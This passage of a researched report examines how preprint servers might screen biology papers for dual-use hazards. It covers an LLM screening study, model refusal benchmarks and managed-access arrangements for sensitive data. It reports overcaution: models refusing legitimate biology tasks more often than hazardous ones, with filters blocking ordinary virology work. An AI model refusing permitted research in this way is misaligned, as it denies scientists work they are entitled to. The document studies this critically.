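Selecting papers by subject category alone would save moderators little time unless arXiv left out computer science, and then it would miss many of the AI models built for biology. Using software to sort the computer science papers would save much more. Moderators could then spend ten minutes on each relevant paper and still use less than a third of the time needed to check every paper for two minutes.

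The result depends heavily on the assumption that the software picks out 5% of computer science papers. If it picked out 20%, moderators would have about 6,050 papers to check and would need 202 hours at two minutes each. False alarms would add work for experts. If moderators wrongly flagged 1% of the papers they checked and an expert spent half an hour on each false alarm, checking every paper would produce about 400 false alarms a month and take experts about 200 hours. The narrower check in the table's third row would produce about 24 and take them 12 hours.

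The calculation covers only biological hazards, but arXiv also hosts research on computer security and other subjects that people can misuse. The calculation also assumes that moderators would recognize hazardous work. A computer scientist who is well qualified to judge a new model may not know whether its predictions about a protein are dangerous, so arXiv would have to recruit biologists or train its current moderators.

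Nobody would look for hazards in the papers that the software did not flag, so arXiv would need to test the software regularly. Moderators could read a random sample of those papers each month to see whether any should have gone to a biologist. At two minutes each, 500 papers would take about 17 hours. Since hazardous papers are rare, the sample would probably contain none, but it would show whether the software was missing biology papers in general.

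## A language model tested as a screener of bioRxiv abstracts

The software in that calculation would only sort papers by subject, and a person would decide whether each one was hazardous. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested an LLM on the harder job of judging the hazard, using papers that bioRxiv had already posted. They describe the study as ongoing work.

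### From 52,713 papers to 232

The team collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025. A word filter kept the 2,361 (4.5%) that contained terms associated with dangerous agents. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, then scored the 1,000 most recent of those on 17 criteria. Nine criteria describe kinds of dual-use research of concern (DURC), and three describe pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPPs). The other five, which the team calls governance criteria, concern how much usable technical detail an abstract reveals. The team wrote those five for this study and says that nobody outside the team has validated them.

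GPT-4.1 scored each paper three times, from 0 for no evidence of concern to 5 for explicit evidence, and the team averaged the scores. For 232 papers, the average was at least 3 on one or more criteria. The model could give a 3 based on context alone, for instance if the choice of experiment implied a concern that the authors never mentioned.

Of the 232 papers, 114 reached the threshold on a DURC criterion, 142 on a PEPP criterion and 53 on a governance criterion, with some papers counted in more than one group. The PEPP count is probably the least informative, because one of the team's three PEPP criteria depends only on whether the research involves a pathogen that could spread widely, even if no one has enhanced it. A study tracking a natural outbreak could get the top score on that criterion.

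Sharma and colleagues call the flagged content "dual-use-adjacent" and do not claim that the papers are dangerous or that their authors were negligent. In the abstract, the team makes the stronger claim that such content often exceeds "established risk thresholds". But the team chose the threshold of 3 itself, and the US policies it drew on rely on expert judgement, not a score out of five.

Sharma and colleagues also scored two control groups, which can show whether a model gives lower scores to less worrying papers. They do not say which model scored the controls, however, and this matters because the two models they tried gave very different scores to the same papers.

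### Whether the model agrees with itself

An LLM can answer the same question differently each time, so the team measured how well the three runs agreed. It used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between runs with the disagreement that would arise if someone shuffled the scores at random among the papers:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Identical runs give an alpha of 1, and runs that agree no better than chance give 0. Researchers commonly want an alpha of at least 0.80 before they rely on a measurement, and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.80.

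Alpha is much stricter than percentage agreement when most papers score zero. Suppose a model reads 1,000 papers twice and flags 20 each time, but only ten of the flagged papers are the same. The two runs agree on 980 papers, or 98%, and disagree on 20. Two runs that each flagged 20 papers at random would disagree on only about 39. Alpha is one minus the ratio of actual to chance disagreement, so here it is about 0.49.

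With GPT-4.1, eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, one of them only by rounding up from 0.668. None reached 0.80. On the other nine, the model's scores for the same abstracts varied too much between runs to support even tentative conclusions, although averaging three runs reduces some of that variation.

The team repeated the scoring with GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. According to the paper's text, ten criteria reached 0.67 with this model, but the table shows only five.

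The two models scored the papers very differently. GPT-4.1 gave the 1,000 papers a mean score of 1.16, while GPT-OSS gave them 0.19, about a sixth as much. The team would presumably have flagged far fewer than 232 papers if it had used GPT-OSS with the same threshold. The study doesn't show which model was more accurate.

It is also unclear which scores were averaged to get 1.16. A chart in the appendix shows that most papers scored zero on most criteria, so a mean of 1.16 across all 17 criteria would be surprisingly high. The figure may instead be the mean of each paper's highest score.

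Models also set different thresholds on less sensitive questions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared several models with experts who had judged the relevance of 24 papers on microbes and cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated all 24 relevant, while GPT-5 Nano rated 13 only somewhat relevant. The models' explanations covered the main points the experts raised, so the models had apparently understood the papers but applied different thresholds for relevance. A server that switched to a newer model could therefore change its screening standard unintentionally.

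### Topic and hazard

A model can give consistent answers that are all wrong. The team had no expert judgements of which papers were really of concern, so the sensitivity and precision of its screen are unknown. The appendix describes the many zeros as consistent with a calibrated model, but a model that missed every hazard would also produce many zeros.

GPT-4.1 read only titles and abstracts. Abstracts describe a study's topic and findings, but the details that might help someone repeat the work are usually in the methods, supplementary files or code. The scores therefore reflect topic more than hazard, and the low governance count is not very reassuring. Sharma and colleagues plan to extend the screening to full texts.

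The example paper had already passed peer review at a journal. It had therefore been through more checks than most preprints, which makes it a weak illustration of a gap in oversight. Peer review does not prove the paper harmless, since journals can miss hazards.

All 52,713 papers had passed bioRxiv's own screening. For any flagged paper, bioRxiv's screeners may have missed a problem, seen one and decided that the benefits outweighed it, or correctly found none. The phrase "blind spot" in the title implies that nobody looked. The team did not have the papers that bioRxiv declined, so it could not test whether the model would have caught them.

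Some criteria also have different names in different tables, which makes it harder to tell which ones GPT-4.1 scored reliably.

The word filter adds another uncertainty, because the model never read the 50,352 papers the filter discarded. Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, discuss 62 papers, most of which they think meet US criteria for dangerous research. Only 12 used the phrase "gain of function" in the title or abstract, so a search for that phrase would have missed four out of five. Sharma and colleagues probably missed a smaller share because they searched for many terms, but they did not check how much they missed.

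A longer word list would catch more, but a broad enough list can remove most of a collection. In *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, Meng and Zhang (2025) applied three lists of increasing breadth to the same collection of coronavirus papers, which removed 0.46%, 20.87% and 70.40% of it. The 4.5% match rate on bioRxiv likewise depends heavily on the team's choice of words.

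### Precision when hazards are rare

GPT-4.1 flagged 23.2% of the 1,000 most recent papers that passed the word filter. At that rate, it would have flagged about 548 of the 2,361 papers that passed over two years, or roughly five a week. If five of those 548 warranted restriction, precision would be about 0.9%, and the other 543 flags would be false alarms.

Five is an assumed figure, but probably not a low one. The American Society for Microbiology and Nature Publishing Group once flagged manuscripts for dual-use concerns at rates that would yield between 10 and 20 in a collection of 52,713 papers. They rejected none of the manuscripts they flagged.

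Godbold and colleagues provide a more recent base rate. They found 20,099 papers with "gain of function" in the title or abstract, but nearly three-quarters were about human genetics and mentioned no microbe. After software and people sorted the rest, 145 papers appeared to concern dangerous research. Of those, 59 were reviews, commentaries or policy papers, and 47 dealt with drug resistance. They counted 15 papers, 0.07% of the total, as experiments that met the criteria. Godbold and colleagues argue that such research can be necessary if scientists do it safely, so even these 15 would not necessarily warrant restriction.

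The workload would be modest despite the precision of 0.9%. If an expert spent half an hour on each flagged paper, five a week would take less than three hours. By August 2025, bioRxiv and medRxiv were receiving roughly 7,000 papers a month. If the model flagged the same share of those, experts would have about 17 a week to read. That is about a day's work for one person, although difficult cases would take longer.

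Keeping the experts attentive would be harder. On these assumptions, they would see a paper that warranted restriction about once every five months, after roughly 110 false alarms. Someone who has cleared a hundred flagged papers in a row is likely to expect the next one to be harmless too. If the server held every flagged paper for a week, the false alarms would also delay about 1% of all papers for no benefit.

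Precision says nothing about the hazardous papers that a screen misses. The table shows four situations, each with 548 flagged papers.

| Papers that warrant restriction | Of those, flagged | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 50 | 100% | 9.1% |

The published results are equally consistent with all four rows. If the third row is correct, a server using the screen would waste its experts' time and miss nine out of ten hazardous papers, whereas if the first row is correct, the experts would catch them all. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms in every case, but without papers that experts have already judged, nobody can tell how many hazardous papers it would let through.

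### How newer models judge biological risk

GPT-4.1 was already old when the study came out, so newer models might do better. The closest test of this is *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), which gave ten models 107 biological research tasks. It adapted 61 of the tasks from published studies. The other 46 were fictional requests that looked ordinary but concealed a hazard in an attached data file. Most models ran under two software set-ups, which made 16 combinations of model and set-up.

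When the researchers simply asked for the work, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Most combinations refused legitimate work more often than hazardous work. Those that refused more legitimate tasks also refused more hazardous ones (a correlation of 0.91), which suggests that the refusals had the same cause in both cases. Wintermute and colleagues attribute the refusals to the wording of the requests, since the legitimate tasks contained more alarming-sounding terms.

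The researchers also asked the models to judge whether each task should go ahead, which is closer to what a screener does. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when asked to carry them out. The gain was small, and the sample was also small because the AI companies' safety filters blocked many requests before the models could consider them. In one set-up, GPT-5.5 refused 60% of the legitimate tasks, and the company's filter accounted for two-thirds of those refusals.

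The test is harder than screening preprints in one respect, because few scientists who submit a paper try to disguise its subject. But the filters would be a serious problem for a server, because they would tend to block papers on pathogens, which are the ones it most needs the model to read. Counting each block as a warning would produce false alarms about ordinary virology, while ignoring the blocks would leave those papers without an AI check. The server would probably have to persuade the AI company to lift the filter for its screeners.

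The choice of model also matters. *RefusalBench*, by Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, gave 19 leading models the same 141 biology prompts in May 2026, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The prompts came in matched sets that differed only in how risky the biology was. A separate group of 15 prompts was so clearly unacceptable that any model should have refused, but three models did not. These figures aren't error rates for screening, because refusing to help is a different task from judging a finished paper. They do suggest that AI companies have no common standard that a preprint server could adopt.

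*SciHazard* (2026) similarly argues that models used to judge how harmful scientific texts are lack specialist knowledge and rely on superficial cues instead. The researchers were introducing their own scoring method, so they had an interest in finding fault with existing ones, but Wintermute and colleagues saw much the same pattern.

### What a validation study would need

A validation study would compare the model's flags with the judgements of experts who had not seen them. Researchers already do this for simpler questions. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) used an LLM to sort abstracts into biology and other subjects. Its three authors then labelled 150 abstracts from each group without knowing how the model had classified them. They agreed with the model on 95% of the abstracts it called biology and 89% of those it excluded.

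In that study, pairs of authors initially agreed on 96% of the abstracts they had both read. Experts would agree less often about hazards. Godbold and colleagues asked three specialists, each with at least 15 years' experience, whether 22 virus studies met the US criteria for dangerous research. The specialists were unanimous on 15 and split on seven. Even that may overstate their agreement, because one specialist wrote the first assessment and the other two responded to it. A validation study should have its experts judge separately and report how often they differ, since no model can be expected to match all the experts when they disagree.

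The experts would also need to judge whether a server should post each paper, hold it for advice or decline it, rather than whether the paper is "of concern". A paper can meet the definition of DURC and still be fine to post.

Measuring precision would take fairly little work. If three experts each spent half an hour on each of the 232 flagged papers, they would need 348 hours in total. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier combined machine learning with expert review to map about 7,000 papers on experiments that strengthen or weaken pathogens, so larger projects of this kind are feasible.

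Measuring sensitivity is much harder, because the experts would have to search the unflagged papers too. Suppose they read a random 300 of the 50,352 papers that the word filter discarded and found none that were hazardous. That result would still be compatible with about 500 hazardous papers in the rest. To be 95% confident that fewer than ten remained, they would have to read about 13,000 and find none.

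The alternative is to mix known hazards into the test. Wintermute and colleagues wrote fictional tasks for this purpose, published one example of each kind and restricted access to the rest. Experts could write fictional manuscripts in the same way. This would avoid circulating real dangerous findings and prevent a model from recognising a famous case, but the test would cover only hazards the experts had thought of.

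openRxiv has better material, in the form of the manuscripts that its screeners declined or sent to specialists. With suitable confidentiality, its staff could run a model on the full text of those papers and a sample of ordinary ones, then compare the results with their own decisions. This would also show whether the model catches anything that people miss. The researchers would have to fix the model, the instructions and the threshold in advance, and repeat the test whenever they changed one of them.

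### Sending unpublished manuscripts to a model

Sharma and colleagues used abstracts that were already public, so confidentiality was not a problem. A server that used a commercial model to screen papers before posting them would send each unpublished manuscript to an outside company, including any it later decided to withhold.

In November 2026, the editors of two medical journals raised a common objection in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026), warning that a company may use an uploaded manuscript to train its models. They cite two recent disputes, in which a biologist and a mathematician questioned whether Anthropic and OpenAI had used their work in discoveries the companies announced. Both companies deny it. The disputes don't prove a leak, but they show how hard it is for an outsider to find out what has happened to material once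 a company has it.

A contract could forbid training on manuscripts and require the company to delete them. Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, argue that without clear guarantees of this kind, research committees can't be sure who will see the documents they upload. The model's answers about hazardous papers would need the same protection, because a record of which papers it flagged, and why, would be more useful to someone planning harm than the same papers scattered among thousands of others.

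A preprint server could run GPT-OSS on its own computers, which would help with privacy, but it could not do this with GPT-4.1. The two models' scores differ sixfold for unknown reasons, so a server choosing between them would have to weigh privacy against that difference. Hosseini and colleagues add that a local system needs technical staff, computing power and maintenance, which could cancel out the savings.

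Jackson and colleagues forbid their reviewers and editors to use even a local model to assess manuscripts. They fear that a manuscript could influence the answers the model later gives a reviewer about the reviewer's own research. That risk is much smaller for a server's screening system, because nobody would use it for research and it could start afresh with each paper. Jackson and colleagues also object that they want the reviewer's own opinion. This matters less at openRxiv, where people make every screening decision and a model could only advise them.

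### The authors' four proposals

Sharma and colleagues base their proposals on a three-step argument: preprints contain sensitive technical detail, LLMs can explain it to people with little training, and commercial laboratory services could then help those people attempt dangerous experiments. They acknowledge that they tested only whether preprints contain such detail, not what anyone could do with it. They also suggest that their method could help select papers to leave out of AI training data.

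None of the four proposals needs a new law, a treaty or a central authority. One is that preprint servers let authors tick boxes to declare that a paper contains DURC-relevant content. The server would still post the paper, but others could filter on the label. This is less strict than Smith and Sandbrink's idea of rejecting papers that lack a declaration, but it also relies on authors recognising the problem. A public label would also point readers to the most sensitive papers, so it would be safer if only the server's staff could see the answers.

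Another proposal is for journals to publish abstracts openly and put the detailed methods under managed access, as some genetic databases do with their data. But the study presents the abstracts themselves as a concern, and this proposal would leave them open. It would also have little effect if the authors had already posted the methods in a preprint. And somebody would have to decide who gets access, a task that no agency would take on for the H5N1 papers.

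The remaining two proposals would act earlier, although Sharma and colleagues also write that the only feasible place for large-scale safeguards before publication is the information itself. They want applicants for grants in high-consequence research to complete a short DURC self-assessment. But the 2024 policy already required scientists funded by the US government to flag such grant proposals. A self-assessment in grant applications would also miss unexpected results and work that a university funds itself, as Boston University said it had done.

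Finally, they suggest that biosafety committees use simple screening tools to decide which applications experts should review first. An application describes the planned experiments in detail, so it would give a model more information than an abstract does. But Hosseini and colleagues point out that the risk also depends on the staff, the building and the safety equipment, and that a plan suitable for one institution may be wrong for another. They would have AI find similar past applications to help a committee decide consistently, while people assess the risk. A committee that let a tool set the order of review would also have to examine some low-scoring applications closely to learn what the tool had missed.

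## Two AI-assisted biology studies and how they were released

At least one study now has the kind of access system that nobody could arrange for the H5N1 papers in 2012. In October 2025 *Science* published a Microsoft-led paper on AI and DNA-order screening, and a nonprofit organisation held the paper's most sensitive data and code for vetted applicants. A month earlier, a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research centre in California, had posted a preprint about AI-designed viruses and relied on its own precautions. bioRxiv hosted preprints of both studies, so most of the difference in how they were released came from what the teams did before uploading them.

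### Two years of arranged disclosure

Companies that make DNA to order check many orders for sequences that someone could misuse. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the December 2024 preprint of the Microsoft study, that AI could redesign hazardous proteins so that some companies' software missed them. They also reported that updated software caught nearly all the versions most likely to work.

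Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann had found the weakness in autumn 2023 while preparing for a workshop. They quietly showed their first report to a few trusted contacts, some of them in government, according to Microsoft Research's *Ideas* (2025), a podcast in which four of the authors discuss the project. At the workshop, one official told Horvitz that he probably didn't want to distribute the report. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) identifies the official as Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the National Security Council. On the podcast, Horvitz mentions only biosecurity leads at a different White House office.

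Horvitz and Wittmann also approached the heads of two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Each new partner increased the risk of a leak, so the team needed a rule about whom to tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Jacob Beal, whose employer makes order-screening software, raised the question. The team reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours could be included, since telling them gave away very little.

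For the rest, the team followed a practice from computer security, where people who find a flaw keep it secret until a fix is available. The team worked in confidence for about ten months. Around July 2024 it alerted the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members in ten countries, and pointed members to the updated software. The preprint followed five months later, and the *Science* paper ten months after that.

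Wittmann said on the podcast that the first fix took a week or two, but deciding what to publish in the paper took between a year and a half and nearly two years.

James Diggans, a vice president at Twist who chairs the consortium, explained part of the delay at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). The experts who reviewed the draft disagreed widely, mostly according to how much risk each would accept. The most cautious reviewers had outsized influence because the team kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. Nobody could settle the disagreements by experiment, since that would have meant making the proteins and testing whether they were dangerous.

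This procedure gave every reviewer a veto. Under the same rule, the divided advisory board could not have cleared Fouchier's H5N1 paper. Reviewers may not always disagree this much, though. At the same workshop, Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds AI models of proteins, said its outside reviewers had agreed fairly easily. The company had asked them to consider concrete, immediate risks, not hypothetical ones. This instruction makes agreement easier, but it could also exclude the risks that matter most with a new technology.

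Peer review then led the authors to disclose more. *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the study, according to The Tech. Horvitz says only that the reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details that the authors had withheld. The authors then proposed managed access, and the journal accepted it. According to Tessa Alexanian, one of the authors, the final paper contains much more information than the preprint did. This is the opposite of what people usually fear about preprints.

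### How the IBBIS arrangement works

Alexanian is technical lead at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), the nonprofit that holds the withheld material. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and an expert committee reviews the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before receiving any material. Horvitz described these steps in Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025).

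The authors sorted the withheld material into three tiers: the redesigned protein sequences, the same sequences with a record of whether the order-screening software had flagged them, and the code. They judged the second tier more sensitive than the first. For each item, they asked how much it would help someone planning harm beyond what that person could already do with public tools. Alexanian said this comparison let them publish more than they otherwise would have, because some details that sounded alarming added little to what was already available.

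IBBIS assumes that most applicants should succeed. They need a reason for wanting the material and either a tie to a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. If IBBIS refuses, it tells the applicant why and invites a reply. The authors modelled this on how DNA companies vet their customers.

There are reasons to vet people as well as content. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that content filters are poorly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new design will do. They propose three levels of checks on users of biological AI tools, inspired by banks' anti-money-laundering rules. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of when AI models should refuse biology questions, notes that neighbouring fields already verify users by their institution, but that nobody has done this systematically for AI and biosecurity.

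Microsoft paid for the scheme by giving IBBIS an endowment of undisclosed size to run it in perpetuity. The arrangement allows material to be released once the risk has faded, and transferred to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. *Science* agreed to publish a paper whose full data and code were available only on application. Horvitz believes it is the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access as a way to manage an information hazard.

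Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have published how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has refused or how long a decision takes. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the committee is turning away legitimate researchers or approving almost everyone. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, a follow-up that the team published in July 2026, uses the same arrangement, withholding its supplementary data and directing requests to IBBIS.

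### The bacteriophage preprint

The Stanford and Arc team's preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, appeared on bioRxiv in September 2025. It reported that AI models called Evo had designed genomes for working bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria.

The team took its main precautions before and during the research. It left viruses that infect people, animals or plants out of the models' training data, worked only on harmless bacteriophages, and did the experiments in a secure laboratory, according to The Next Web's *‘The governance does not exist’*. In the paper, the team also called for more effective approaches to biosecurity. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* describes the safeguards as "largely voluntary".

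EvolutionaryScale similarly left data out when training one of its own models, and Sofroniew said this made the model worse at some tasks that matter to people who study viruses or develop vaccines. The protection may also be temporary, since CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that users can reverse such exclusions after a model's release. The newer of the two models, Evo 2, is openly available with its code, and Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points out that developers find it harder to control how people use a tool once it has spread.

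bioRxiv posted the paper, but neither the server nor the authors seem to have said publicly who screened it, how long that took or whether anyone sought advice. Screening at bioRxiv is usually a matter of days, and openRxiv first publicly committed to specialist screening 13 months after this preprint appeared.

bioRxiv was probably right to post the paper. The viruses were no danger to people, and a mixture of them had overcome bacteria that resisted natural bacteriophages, which could eventually help patients with antibiotic-resistant infections. Evo 2 had been public since February 2025, so declining the paper would have withheld a demonstration of the tool without restricting access to the tool itself. A screener might still have worried that the demonstration would encourage others to try more dangerous viruses.

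*Science* published the paper in August 2026 after peer review. Tom Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University wrote in an accompanying commentary that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists but "the governance to safely steer it does not". Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, told *Scientific American* that scientists should be very cautious about extending the work to viruses that infect more complex life, and should not do so without safeguards. Toby Webster of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that researches safeguards for biotechnology, said the field was "running on a lot of goodwill" and that developers often lacked official guidance.

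Tom Ellis of Imperial College London was less worried. He called the threat "very overblown" and said the team had chosen the smallest and easiest genome to make. He and the others disagree largely about how quickly the technique will extend to harder cases, and there is little evidence to settle this. Allison Berke of RAND, a US research organisation, said it isn't clear how a model's training data affect what it can do, or how fast the ability to design viruses is improving.

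None of these experts is quoted as saying that bioRxiv should have refused the preprint. Their comments, made after the journal version came out, were mostly about the direction of the research and the lack of rules for it. Readers could find a public evaluation of the preprint on the review site PREreview, but Inglesby and Hanke's commentary came out about 11 months after the paper. A server that wanted to post such a paper quickly could invite a similar commentary and publish it with the paper, as journals have done with editorials.

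### When a delay is worth having

| | Microsoft-led study | Bacteriophage study |
|---|---|---|
| First public version | bioRxiv, December 2024 | bioRxiv, September 2025 |
| Journal version | *Science*, October 2025 | *Science*, August 2026 |
| Known outside consultation before the preprint | Officials, biosecurity specialists and DNA companies | None reported |
| Main precautions | Fixing the software first, then withholding data and code | Excluding some training data and using only bacteriophages |
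| Access now | IBBIS vets applicants for the withheld material | Evo 2 is openly available |

The Microsoft and bacteriophage teams faced different problems, so their different release decisions don't show that only the Microsoft team was careful. The Microsoft team had found a fixable flaw. A few dozen companies needed the fix, most of them in one consortium, and they could install it before the public heard about the flaw. The team therefore had a clear reason to keep the flaw secret until July 2024 and a natural point at which to disclose it.

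The bacteriophage team had demonstrated a capability that no software update could protect against. A year's delay would have helped only if governments had used the time to write rules. They might not have, since even the US policy of July 2026 left computational work largely unregulated.

Even for the Microsoft paper, the later part of the delay is harder to justify. The companies had the updated software by mid-2024, and after that the researchers were mainly deciding how much detail to release and to whom. If a system like IBBIS's had already been running, they could perhaps have published the full paper a year earlier. Wittmann hopes other teams will now need much less than a year and a half.

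Few other teams could have done what Microsoft did. It had contacts in the White House, its own security specialists and the money for an endowment, and most laboratories have none of these. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from RAND, says institutions also lack clear guidance on what to disclose, and offers them a process for assessing information before, during and after a project.

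The bacteriophage team's precautions needed no outside partners and came at an earlier stage of the research. The team limited what its experiments could produce by choosing what to train on and which viruses to make, whereas the Microsoft team's arrangement dealt with findings that already existed. But nobody outside the bacteriophage project had to agree that its precautions were sufficient, so bioRxiv's screeners would have had to judge that, probably within days. The Microsoft preprint's screeners received a manuscript that outside experts had been cutting for months.

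### Objections to managed access

Managed access can disadvantage scientists at little-known institutions, and IBBIS's willingness to consider people without an affiliation only partly solves this. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in January 2026, Carter recommends transparent criteria that gatekeepers apply consistently, and secure interfaces that let people use a tool without receiving a copy. At the National Academies workshop, Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, suggested that scientists with fewer resources help design the rules.

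These measures would help, but a consistent rule can still be unfair. If everyone must show a history of relevant publications, newcomers will fail even if the committee treats all applicants alike. The only way to find out whether a rule is unfair is to publish the results by country and type of institution.

Waiting is also a burden, especially for people with short contracts. Biohub, a research organisation that offers biological AI models, warns in its *Request for Research Access* form that reviews may take up to 30 days. A month's delay matters little in a three-year project but could be harmful during an outbreak, so a gatekeeper would need a faster review process for emergencies.

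Replication also becomes harder, since only people willing to apply for access can test the study. If a researcher found a mistake and could prove it only by revealing the restricted data, the non-disclosure terms could prevent them from publishing the proof. IBBIS could deal with this by letting its committee confirm the mistake and publish the conclusion.

The defenders' best reply is that managed access made the work easier to check than it would otherwise have been. The authors were never going to release everything, and the preprint showed how little they would publish without an access system. Alexanian said that scientists who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design found even the preprint more convincing than earlier papers on AI and biosecurity, because it contained real data. Diggans warned that excessive caution can hold back research on countermeasures, which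 is a reason to keep the restricted portion small.

IBBIS decides who gets access, handles complaints from those it refuses and employs one of the paper's authors. Several other authors work for companies that make or use the software the study tested. They have a security reason to keep the results private, but also a commercial one, since publishing the software's failures could hurt their companies' business. Nothing suggests that IBBIS has favoured anyone, and the promise to give reasons for refusals makes arbitrary decisions harder to hide. Allowing appeals to someone outside IBBIS and the author team would be a stronger protection.

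The plan for a successor addresses the risk that IBBIS closes, but not the risk that it makes poor decisions. Having more gatekeepers would reduce the dependence on one. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, is setting up its own tiered access for a collection of AI tools. But with several gatekeepers, an applicant might have to satisfy each one separately, and someone refused by a strict committee could try a more lenient one.

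Data can also leak. Agreements for sensitive health data often forbid passing files on and require users to report unauthorised access and to return or destroy the data at the end, as Stony Brook University's *NIH Controlled-Access Data* describes. Such terms discourage carelessness, but they are less effective against someone who intends to break them, and a file cannot be recalled once it is on the internet.

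The risk also grows with every approval. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the material in a given year, and the recipients act independently. With n recipients, the chance of at least one leak that year is:

chance of a leak = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten recipients and 39% with fifty. The 1% is only an assumption, but whatever the true figure, the risk grows as IBBIS approves more applicants. Tiered access reduces the risk, because many people may need only the least sensitive files. Carter's secure interfaces would reduce it further, at least for software, since users would have nothing to copy.

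A leak would also matter less if the material were not very dangerous. Nobody has made the redesigned proteins in a laboratory, so it is unknown how many would be harmful. As AI tools improve, the withheld files may eventually add little to what anyone could produce, and IBBIS could then release them.

Managed access costs money and covers only people who cooperate. Jaime Yassif of NTI told the National Academies workshop that academics and small companies could not afford such systems without help from government funders. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison pointed out that many developers skip publication and post their models on their own websites. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Withholding one paper's code achieves little if an equivalent tool is already free to download,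 so the authors' practice of comparing each item with what was already public is worth copying.

### What a server would need

Preprint servers already host papers whose data are stored elsewhere. A committee holds some of the patient data for *Reference intervals reimagined with IRIS for earlier detection and better disease monitoring*, a medical study with a preprint on medRxiv, and considers requests for access. The data are restricted to protect privacy, which is also the concern in NIH's *Designating Scientific Data for Controlled Access*, which helps researchers decide when data about their participants need protection. A server could use the same procedure for security cases, but it would need different criteria for what to restrict.

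Before posting, the server should ask the outside organisation to confirm that it holds the material and is ready to take applications. Nobody could have confirmed this for the H5N1 papers. The paper should then state in general terms what the authors have withheld, and explain how to apply for it. In the Social Science Data Editors' model statement for confidential school data, the author names a contact, warns that access can take some months, and promises to help with replication for two years after publication. A server could ask for the same, and for the name of whoever takes over if the organisation closes.

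Someone would also have to check the withheld material, because authors might invent a security concern to hide bad data, as Smith and Sandbrink feared. The organisation holding the files could have an expert check whether they exist and match the paper, then report the result confidentially to the server's staff. The staff would not need to handle or secure the sensitive files themselves.

The screeners' own job would be to make sure the public part doesn't reveal what the authors meant to restrict. They would have to check every revised version, as well as supplementary files and linked code, which an Affiliate might not normally open. The Microsoft paper gained a good deal of detail between the preprint and the journal, and authors who add detail in a revision could put back something that they and their advisers had agreed to leave out.

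All of this assumes that the sensitive part can be separated from the rest. The Microsoft team could report that the software had a flaw and that the companies had fixed it without publishing the sequences. The bacteriophage team could have placed its own data and code with IBBIS, but the model was already public, and the experts were most concerned by the paper's main finding, that the model worked.

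## Biosecurity data levels, a proposal to control data before publication

Once Evo 2 was public, no preprint server could limit what people did with it. The data that such models learn from could be controlled earlier. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February, proposed that governments, funders and other organisations restrict access to a narrow set of data about pathogens. A longer paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), detailed the proposal. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to how much the data could add to AI models' dangerous abilities, and proposes stricter controls at each successive level.

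The *Science* authors include Michael Imperiale, who sat on the board that reviewed the H5N1 papers, and Tom Inglesby, who co-wrote the commentary on the bacteriophage study. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, trace the idea to the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on early genetic engineering. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, but according to the *Science* abstract, they endorsed an earlier, more general appeal that the framework expands on.

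### How a harmless paper can carry hazardous data

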